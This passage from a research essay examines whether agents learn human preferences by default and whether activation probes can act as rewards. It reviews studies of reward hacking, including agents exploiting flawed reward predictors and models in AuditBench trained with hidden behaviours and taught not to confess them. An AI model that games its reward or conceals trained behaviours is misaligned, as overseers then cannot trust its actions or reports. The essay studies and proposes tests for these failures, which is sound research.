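2. Label 50 states and train a predictor p on the agent's activations.
3. Train the agent further on a reward based on p.
4. Extract a new predictor and repeat.

Wichers suggests replacing the original reward in the third step. But if the agent earns reward only for the human's contentment, its best policy is probably never to touch an apple. A more useful reward would be

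r = apples collected + λ · p(s),

where λ sets how much contentment is worth. If taking an extra apple gains 1 point but leaves the human discontented for ten steps, a perfect predictor stops the agent from taking it as long as λ is above 0.1.

The choice of label also matters more than before. If Wichers's label had covered only anger, the agent could have earned the full reward by frightening the human away.

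### Errors that an agent finds and exploits

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) provides the earlier evidence. People watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip that showed better behaviour. A network learned to assign rewards so that the chosen clips tended to have higher totals, using the formula that Brown and Young later applied to agents. A second network, the agent, trained on those rewards. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

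This worked because people kept comparing new clips while the agent trained. When the researchers used only comparisons from the beginning of training, the results were poor. In the video game *Pong*, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. The reward network had learned only part of what mattered from the early clips, and the agent had moved on to situations those clips didn't cover.

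Wichers's 50 labels have the same weakness, because they describe states that the old agent visited. A high AUC does little to rule out the problem. If the predictor mistakenly gives its highest score to 1% of the discontented humans in the data, correcting the error would raise the AUC by at most 0.01. But an agent trained on that score is rewarded for seeking out those cases, and it may spend most of its time there.

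### Predictors that track something else

The predictor may also have learned a different rule that fits the labels. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network to predict the reward in a gridworld where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal block, which it covers when it arrives. The network gave the right answers in that world. But when they removed the block from the picture, the network's output was close to 1, although the agent had reached nothing. With two blocks, its output was close to 0 even when the agent had reached one of them. The network had learned to predict a reward whenever no goal block was visible.

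In the video game *Seaquest*, a similar network focused mainly on the score display. A network for *Breakout* focused on the ball instead, because the score in that game changes one step too late to be useful.

The obvious equivalent in the apple world is a predictor that counts apples. Suppose half of the humans have a limit of 4 and half a limit of 8, and the predictor's rule is "fewer than 4 apples". An agent trained on it would treat every human as if their limit were 4, so it would anger nobody but collect fewer apples than it could. With the rule "fewer than 6 apples", it would anger the humans whose limit is 4.

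A wrong rule doesn't always lead to bad behaviour. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on their mistaken reward, and these did almost as well as agents trained on the true one, even in a world with two goal blocks. But they point out that an object that destroyed goal blocks would strongly attract such an agent. A hole in the apple world might attract an agent in the same way, because the agent could keep the count low by dropping surplus apples into it, and the human would lose them.

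A subtler mistake is to reward something that usually leads to what a person wants. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show that this can go badly wrong in a world with three states. The agent waits in a common state worth 0, passes through an unpleasant intermediate state worth −1, and reaches a goal worth a large amount M. It then returns to the common state and has to wait a long time for its next chance.

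For example, let M be 20 and the average wait 100 steps. An agent that goes through the whole cycle earns 19 points in 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate state 1 point instead of −1, because it leads to the goal. Under the learned reward, the full cycle earns 21 points in 102 steps, or about 0.21 per step, but staying in the intermediate state earns 1 per step. The agent therefore stays there forever and earns a true reward of −1 per step, which is the worst possible result.

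Marklund and colleagues prove that a standard way of learning rewards from comparisons can make this mistake when people choose between clips partly by what they expect to happen next. A predictor built on the apple agent's activations might make a related mistake. The last hidden layer is used to estimate future reward, so with only 50 labels the predictor may partly learn whether the *agent's* expected reward is high. In the apple world, that expected reward follows the human's mood fairly closely, as Wichers's classifier on the Q-values showed.

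### Activations that change under the predictor

If the agent is rewarded by a predictor that reads the agent's own activations, training also changes those activations. The same picture may then get a different score as training continues, even though the human's mood in it hasn't changed. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the network to favour rewarding actions, so it doesn't directly push the activations towards a higher score, but the actions and the activations depend on the same weights. An apple agent with a new reward also has to estimate a new quantity, so its last layer would probably change a lot.

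There is little direct evidence on how well probes keep working after reinforcement learning. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes a preliminary run in which language models were trained this way and the AUC of their existing probes changed by at most 0.002. However, the models' activations had hardly changed either, so the paper draws no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general.

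The simplest remedy is to freeze a copy of the old agent and run it on every picture alongside the new one. The predictor reads the frozen copy, so further training can't change the predictor's scores. But the frozen copy may not represent the human correctly in situations that only the new agent reaches.

### Probes as rewards for language models

Two studies from 2026 trained language models on rewards from probes. The results show that a predictor built on a network's activations can work as a reward. They aren't evidence that agents learn preferences by default, because the probed models had already learned from huge amounts of human writing.

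In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to make fewer false factual claims. One pair of probes found factual claims in the model's answers and flagged those that were probably false. The model then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim. A second pair of probes scored its retractions and corrections, and these scores formed the main part of its reward. All the probes were trained on labels from a larger model with access to web search. During Gemma's training, the reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model.

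The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. Only 10 percentage points of this reduction came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place. Successful retractions and corrections contributed another 13 points. Inserting them into the answer as the model wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which contributed the remaining 35. The system also generated 32 candidate responses to each flagged claim and used the probes to help choose among them. Adding the same monitoring and inserted responses to the original model, without training, reduced false claims by roughly 31%. Much of the 58% therefore came from using probes while the model was writing rather than as a reward.

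Prasad and colleagues looked for signs that the model had learned to exploit the probes. The trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it hadn't simply become more cautious. The reward probes also worked as well on its activations as on the frozen copy's. These results are encouraging, but training lasted only 360 steps, and the researchers note that longer training might change them. They also used much the same grading system to label the training data and to evaluate the final model, so the evaluation could miss errors that were also in the labels.

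They used probes to reduce cost, as Wichers had. They spent about $3,800 computing rewards for the first 300 steps, and estimated that the larger model with web search would have cost about $344,000.

In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for science answers that met a list of criteria. A linear probe on a separate, frozen model judged whether an answer met each criterion. They trained the probe on 3,766 judgments by the larger model GPT-4o, at a cost of about $2.43, and repeated the experiment with frozen models of four sizes. The rewarded model scored 0.232 out of 1 before training.

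| Size of the frozen model | Accuracy of its probe on a fixed set of answers (F1) | Score of the model trained on its probe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4 billion | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8 billion | 0.864 | 0.506 |

All four probes worked as rewards, and the best one outperformed an ordinary 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts (0.594). But the most accurate probe produced the worst of the four trained models. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger models' probes scored too many answers near the maximum. Their training method compares the rewards for several answers to the same question, so the model learns little when those rewards are all the same. Some of the ordering may also be due to chance, since training runs vary.

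So in the apple world, an AUC of 0.93 doesn't guarantee a better reward than an AUC of 0.80, because the agent responds to the size of the scores and AUC measures only their order. A predictor that gives content humans 0.51 and angry ones 0.49 has a perfect AUC, but the agent would gain only 0.02 · λ per step by keeping the human content, and a single apple could easily outweigh that.

### Repeating the process

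Wichers hoped that further rounds would improve the reward, but it isn't obvious how they would. In the second round, the reward depends on the first predictor's score, so the agent's activations will probably come to represent that score, including its mistakes. A new predictor can correct these mistakes only if the new labels cover states where the first predictor was wrong. The experimenter should therefore label states that the latest agent visits, as Christiano and colleagues did.

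*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied repeated rounds of this kind with language models, retraining the reward model on new feedback each round. The models exploited errors in the reward less as the rounds went on, though the gains became smaller. Starting each round from the original model was robust but limited how much the models could optimise the reward. Models that started from other points often failed to recover if they had exploited the reward in an early round.

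Brown and Young's maze experiments suggest another reason to train a new agent in each round, with the old one frozen to supply the reward. An agent that trains first on apples and then on the human's contentment may keep pursuing apples in situations that the second stage doesn't cover. A new agent would avoid this problem. Keeping apples in the reward, as in the formula with λ, could make it worse, because Brown and Young's agents learned a new feature less well when the two goals had another feature in common. It is unknown whether the same happens with apples and angry humans.

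A simulated human makes it easy to test the whole proposal, because the experimenter can compute the human's true contentment at every step without showing it to the agent. New agents would train on apples plus one of three rewards for contentment: the true preference function, a predictor trained on the old agent's activations, or a predictor trained on images with the same 50 labels. If predicted contentment keeps rising while true contentment falls, the agent is exploiting the predictor. Christiano and colleagues ran a similar test using artificial comparisons computed from a known reward. In simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 of these comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward.

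Wichers's proposal would be worthwhile only if agents trained on the activation predictor kept the human content more often than agents trained on the image predictor, without giving up more apples.

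## Running the test on language models

The same test can be run on language models instead of agents in a gridworld. An experimenter can write a feedback rule that scores any text, train a language model on those scores, and check whether a probe can recover the rule from the model's activations. The rule replaces the simulated human's preference. The experimenter knows what the rule is, and training on its scores makes it affect what the model learns. Using a written rule also avoids the contradictions in what real people say they want.

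The main difference is that the model receives the preference *as* its reward. The apple agent earned points for apples and met the human's preference only as an obstacle. If a model rewarded for cheerful reviews turns out to represent cheerfulness, its training has worked, but it has not learned a preference by default. Whether a result bears on learning by default therefore depends on how the model met the preference:

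| Training | How the model meets the preference | Does it bear on learning by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | What people want shapes what they write | Yes, on Wentworth's version |
| Feedback that follows the preference | As the reward itself | No |
| Examples or descriptions of the preference | As the material to learn | No |
| Reward for something else, from users who react | As an obstacle | Yes, on Wichers's version |

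### Recovering a known feedback rule

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, ran a test of the second kind. They used small models, with 70 million to about 2 billion parameters, and three sources of feedback. The first was an explicit rule based on VADER, a list of words that human annotators had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The reward for a film review was the sum of its words' ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and 10. For example, a review whose only rated words were "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) earned 1.2. The other two sources were collections of paired answers, one favouring the more helpful and harmless answer and the other the more toxic one.

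After training, the researchers took activations from the five layers whose weights had changed most. They condensed them with sparse autoencoders, networks that represent activations as a list of features, most of them inactive at any moment. They then built sets of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The target score for "great" was the distance between its activations and those for "okay", and the target for "awful" was calculated the same way but given a minus sign. The researchers trained a linear probe to predict these targets from the condensed activations and compared its predictions with the VADER ratings.

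The researchers therefore never gave the probe the ratings, but they set the sign of every target by sorting the words into positive and negative, and took only its size from the network.

| Model | Kendall's τ | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81.4% | 92.2% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82.4% | 90.6% |
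| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76.4% | 84.2% |
| Probe with random weights | −0.037 | 0.55 | – | – |

Kendall's τ is the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. For Pythia-160m, a τ of 0.093 means that the probe ordered only about 55% of pairs correctly, where guessing gives 50%. Marks and colleagues call this correlation strongly significant. The p-value makes pure luck unlikely, but it doesn't measure how strong the relationship is.

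The sign accuracies are also hard to reconcile with the rankings. If half of the tested words were positive, the sign accuracies for Pythia-160m would imply a τ of about 0.36 from pairs of one positive and one negative word alone, even if the probe ranked words of the same sign at random. The published τ of 0.093 would make sense if nearly all the words in the ranking test had the same sign, or if the two tests used different words. The researchers mention that their training data were highly imbalanced.

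Some errors were large. The probe on GPT-Neo-125m gave "precious" a score of −0.81, while the word's rating is 2.7. For Pythia-160m, errors were smaller for words that the trained model generated more often. The researchers suggest that the models had not fully learned the feedback on rarer words. That would fit the idea that agents learn little from rare consequences, but any language model probably represents common words better than rare ones, regardless of feedback.

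### Accuracy that doesn't depend on the feedback

On the two collections of paired answers, the probes only had to classify texts as positive or negative, and they were at least 99.8% accurate for every model. This accuracy does not show that the models had learned the feedback.

The researchers generated positive, neutral and negative versions of texts according to how toxic, dangerous or biased they were. For the models rewarded for toxicity, they swapped the positive and negative labels. Both kinds of probe therefore had to separate harmful texts from harmless ones, which a linear classifier does equally well whichever class is labelled positive. A probe would probably reach the same accuracy on a model that had learned to favour toxic answers, one that had learned to avoid them, and one that had received no feedback at all.

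The researchers also tested whether the models used what the probes found. They asked GPT-4, a larger language model, to describe the condensed features and pick out those related to the film-review task. Switching these off lowered the average reward from 2.07 to 1.96 in Pythia-70m and from 1.95 to 1.69 in Pythia-160m, but left it at 1.43 in GPT-Neo-125m. The first two models therefore seem to rely on some of these features. Switching off the same number of random features might also have lowered the reward, but the researchers report no such comparison.

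### The base model as a control

The test lacks a comparison with the base model, which is the language model before any feedback, when it has only learned to predict text. That text is full of complaints, reviews, advice and apologies, so the base model has probably already learned a lot about what people like. The control proposed for the apple agent, an untrained copy of the network, has learned from neither text nor feedback, so comparing the model with it can't show which of them a preference came from.

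For language models, "by default" is ambiguous. It can mean that predicting text was enough for the model to learn human preferences, which is close to Wentworth's claim, or that a reward for something else was enough, which is Wichers's claim. To test the first claim, an experimenter would probe the base model and compare it with a copy that has random weights. To test the second, the experimenter would use the base model as the control and count only what the later training adds.

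Marks and colleagues compared their probes with a probe that had random weights, not with one trained on the base model. In an appendix, they compared GPT-4's descriptions of features from Pythia-70m before and after the model was tuned on feedback from a sentiment classifier. Of 50 sampled features in the tuned model, 21 had descriptions that mentioned opinions or reviews of films, while 13 of the base model's descriptions concerned sentiment in film reviews. A gap this large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The researchers doubt that so many of the base model's features detect film opinions. They had shown both models only film reviews, so GPT-4 could easily have mistaken a general feature for one about films.

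The importance of the base model is even clearer in *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), which tries to recover the reward behind a feedback-trained model from its outputs. The method fits a linear reward to the *base* model's internal representation, so it can succeed only if the base model already represents the qualities that the feedback rewarded.

A better feedback rule would conflict with what a model learns from ordinary text. The VADER rule sometimes does, because it adds up word scores without regard to grammar. For example, it scores "not bad" as negative because it contains "bad", although the phrase is mild praise. If this penalty were easier to detect in the tuned model than in the base model, using a probe trained on few labels, the difference would have to come from the feedback.

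A test of Wichers's claim would have to reward the model for something other than the preference. For example, a language model could sell train tickets to simulated customers and earn 1 point per sale. Half of the customers want a quiet seat and half want a table, and a customer who gets the wrong offer leaves without buying 40% of the time. A model that ignores the preference earns 0.8 points per customer on average, and one that always makes the right offer earns 1, so the stake is 0.2 points per customer.

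The experimenter could give customers a preference that follows an arbitrary rule, for example that those from towns beginning with A to M want a table. The base model could guess a more natural preference, such as customers with laptops wanting tables, from its training text. The experimenter would then run the same probes on the same conversations in three models: the base model, a model trained with these customers, and a no-stake model whose customers complain about a wrong seat but buy the ticket anyway. The base model surely represents the names of towns, so with enough labels a probe might learn the rule from any of the three. If the model trained with these customers learned the preference by default, its probe would do clearly better than the others when labels are scarce.

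### Finding a planted behaviour without labels

By 2026, researchers were planting known behaviours in much larger models. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) released 56 models built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, which has 70 billion parameters. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, deferring excessively to users or holding a secret geopolitical loyalty. The researchers trained some models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained all the models not to confess to it.

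As a control, the researchers measured how often the original Llama model showed each behaviour without the extra training. Every altered model showed the behaviour it was trained on more strongly than the original did. But the training data contained the behaviours directly, so these models, like those of Marks and colleagues, can't be used to show that a preference arises by default.

They are useful because they pose a harder extraction problem. Anyone who trains a probe on 50 labels already knows which preference to look for. In *AuditBench*, another language model investigated each altered model without being told the behaviour, then made ten guesses. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best tool, which used an auxiliary model to write many different text openings for the altered model to continue. That tool didn't read any activations.

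Tools that read or changed activations raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the behaviour came from documents and the researchers had used the weaker of two methods to prevent confessions. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations. This is discouraging for extraction in the apple world, since an agent that learns from people's reactions never reads a description of what they want. A preference learned that way may be just as hard to find without existing labels for it. The comparison is loose, however, because the models, unlike the apple agent, had also learned to hide their behaviour.

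### A reward function in a model trained on text

Evidence for Wentworth's version must come from models that only predict text. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) claim in *Generalist Reward Models* that any such model already contains a general reward function, which can be computed without further training.

They treat writing as a game in which the state s is the text so far and the action a is the next token, a word or piece of a word. They then use inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain someone's behaviour, much as Shah and colleagues inferred what Alice wanted from the unbroken vase. A language model gives each possible next token a number, called a logit, and converts these numbers into probabilities. Li and colleagues prove that the logits solve one version of the inverse problem if one reads them as Q-values. The reward for a token is then

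r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s′), with V(s) = α · log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / α),

where s′ is the text after adding the token, the sum covers all possible tokens, and α is a constant. Since α · log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where π is the model's probability for the token, the reward also equals

r(s, a) = α · log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

When one adds up the rewards for a whole answer, the V terms cancel except for the one that belongs to the prompt:

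total reward = α · log π(answer | prompt) + V(prompt).

The last term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so the hidden reward function ranks answers by the probability the model assigns them. If one answer has a probability of 0.2 and another 0.05, then with α = 1 their rewards differ by log 4, or about 1.39. Under the formula that Christiano and colleagues used for human choices, people should then prefer the first answer 80% of the time.

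That is correct only if people write good answers more often than bad ones, in just the right proportion. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists this among the proof's assumptions, saying that the training text must consist of nearly optimal demonstrations. Much of what people write is hasty, rude or wrong, and a common answer isn't necessarily a welcome one. The proof also assumes that the chosen token fully determines the next state, which is true while the model is writing but not once a user replies. The proof therefore leaves out the human reactions that Wichers's argument depends on.

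Li and colleagues also bound the error in the predicted preferences by αHε / 2, where H is the length of the answer in tokens and ε is the largest gap between the model's log-probability for any token and the ideal writer's. No error can exceed 1, so for a 500-token answer with α = 1, the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. A real model is very unlikely to be that accurate for every token in every context.

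The method did better in practice than this bound suggests. On RM-Bench, a test in which a reward model must pick the better of two answers, it was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the best of four reward models trained on preferences. Its advantage came from ordinary chat, where it scored 84.7% and none of the four scored above 71.2%. It did worse than the best of them on mathematics, code and safety. On the pairs the benchmark classes as hard, it scored 49.4%, about the same as guessing, though three of the four trained models did no better.

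The test used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. Such tuning usually includes training on preferences, so the result doesn't show that text prediction alone was enough. Running the same benchmark on the untuned version of the model is a necessary control and would be easy to do.

### Probable answers and wanted answers

Using these probabilities as a reward shows how what is common differs from what people want. In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) point out that a model rewarded for its own confidence gets the most reward by always choosing the most probable token. When they trained models to write using this reward, scores on most writing benchmarks still rose, but the text became more predictable and less varied.

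Their correction adds a term based on

log [ π_s(a | s) / π_b(a | s) ],

where π_b is the model's probability for a token before training on high-quality writing, and π_s is its probability afterwards. If the training raised a token's probability from 0.1 to 0.3, the ratio contributes log 3, or about 1.1. If the token had a probability of 0.9 both times, it contributes nothing. The formula uses the earlier model in the same way as a base-model control, by counting only what the later training added. With this correction, a model based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored higher on all nine writing measures than with the plain reward, by between 0.1 and 3.2 points. Language models did the judging.

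A model's output probabilities may also be the wrong place to look for preferences. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards computed from these probabilities with rewards from a linear layer on the model's internal representation. Both can use the same model and preference data, but the rewards from probabilities generalised worse because they relied more on superficial features of the wording. This resembles Wichers's finding that activations predicted the human's mood better than Q-values did, and it fits the success of Prasad and colleagues and of Xie and colleagues in using probes as rewards. But these linear layers learned from preference data, so they show where a preference is easiest to read, not that it was there by default.

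### When a model's concepts match a person's

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) works out when a linear probe trained on a person's feedback would recover what that person wants, even if the person sometimes misjudges what happened.

They assume that the person cares about certain features of an episode and values each in proportion to its strength. In the apple world, suppose the human loses 1 point of contentment for each apple taken and another 3 for each apple bruised:

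value = −1 × (apples taken) − 3 × (apples bruised).

If the agent takes three apples and bruises one of them, the value is −6.

The network doesn't need a separate unit for each of these features, but each feature must be a linear function of its activations. Suppose one unit represents u = taken + bruised and another represents v = taken − bruised. The number taken is then (u + v) / 2, the number bruised is (u − v) / 2, and the correct reward probe is −2u + v. For the episode above, u = 4 and v = 2, so the probe again gives −6. If the network had only the first unit, no probe could distinguish bruising an apple from taking another one.

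The second condition is that the probe should be trained on activations that represent what the human *believes* happened, including any mistakes, and then used on activations that represent what really happened. The same linear translation has to work for both. Suppose the bruise is on the underside of the apple, so the human doesn't notice it and gives feedback of −3. If the probe were trained on activations that represent the bruise, it would learn that bruises don't matter.

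The feedback must also cover enough different situations. If the human only ever sees unbruised apples, any weight on bruises fits its feedback equally well. The human doesn't have to notice every bruise, but it has to notice some. In general, the human must sometimes think each feature that matters is present, in combinations varied enough to separate that feature from the others.

Lang and Forré suggest using a very capable language model to represent what really happened, and they cite evidence that such models represent many human concepts linearly. Representing the person's beliefs is harder, and they call this the most speculative part of their proposal. One option is to prompt the model to consider its input as a typical human evaluator would, though they note that a prompt may change what a model writes without changing its internal representation in the same way. Another is to use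 an earlier, less capable copy of the model, in the hope that it shares the person's blind spots.

These conditions require less of the model than Wentworth's original claim about values. The model must already have the person's *concepts*, and Wentworth was fairly confident that it would. The feedback then supplies the weights that turn those concepts into values. Wichers's experiment avoided the problem of mistaken beliefs because the program always labelled the human's mood correctly.

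The paper is theoretical and reports no experiments, but a simulated world would be a good place for a first test. The experimenter knows how many apples the agent has taken and bruised, and can decide which bruises the simulated human notices. A linear probe for each count would show whether the translation exists. The experimenter could then hide a growing share of the bruises from the simulated human and measure how far the recovered weight moves from −3 towards zero.
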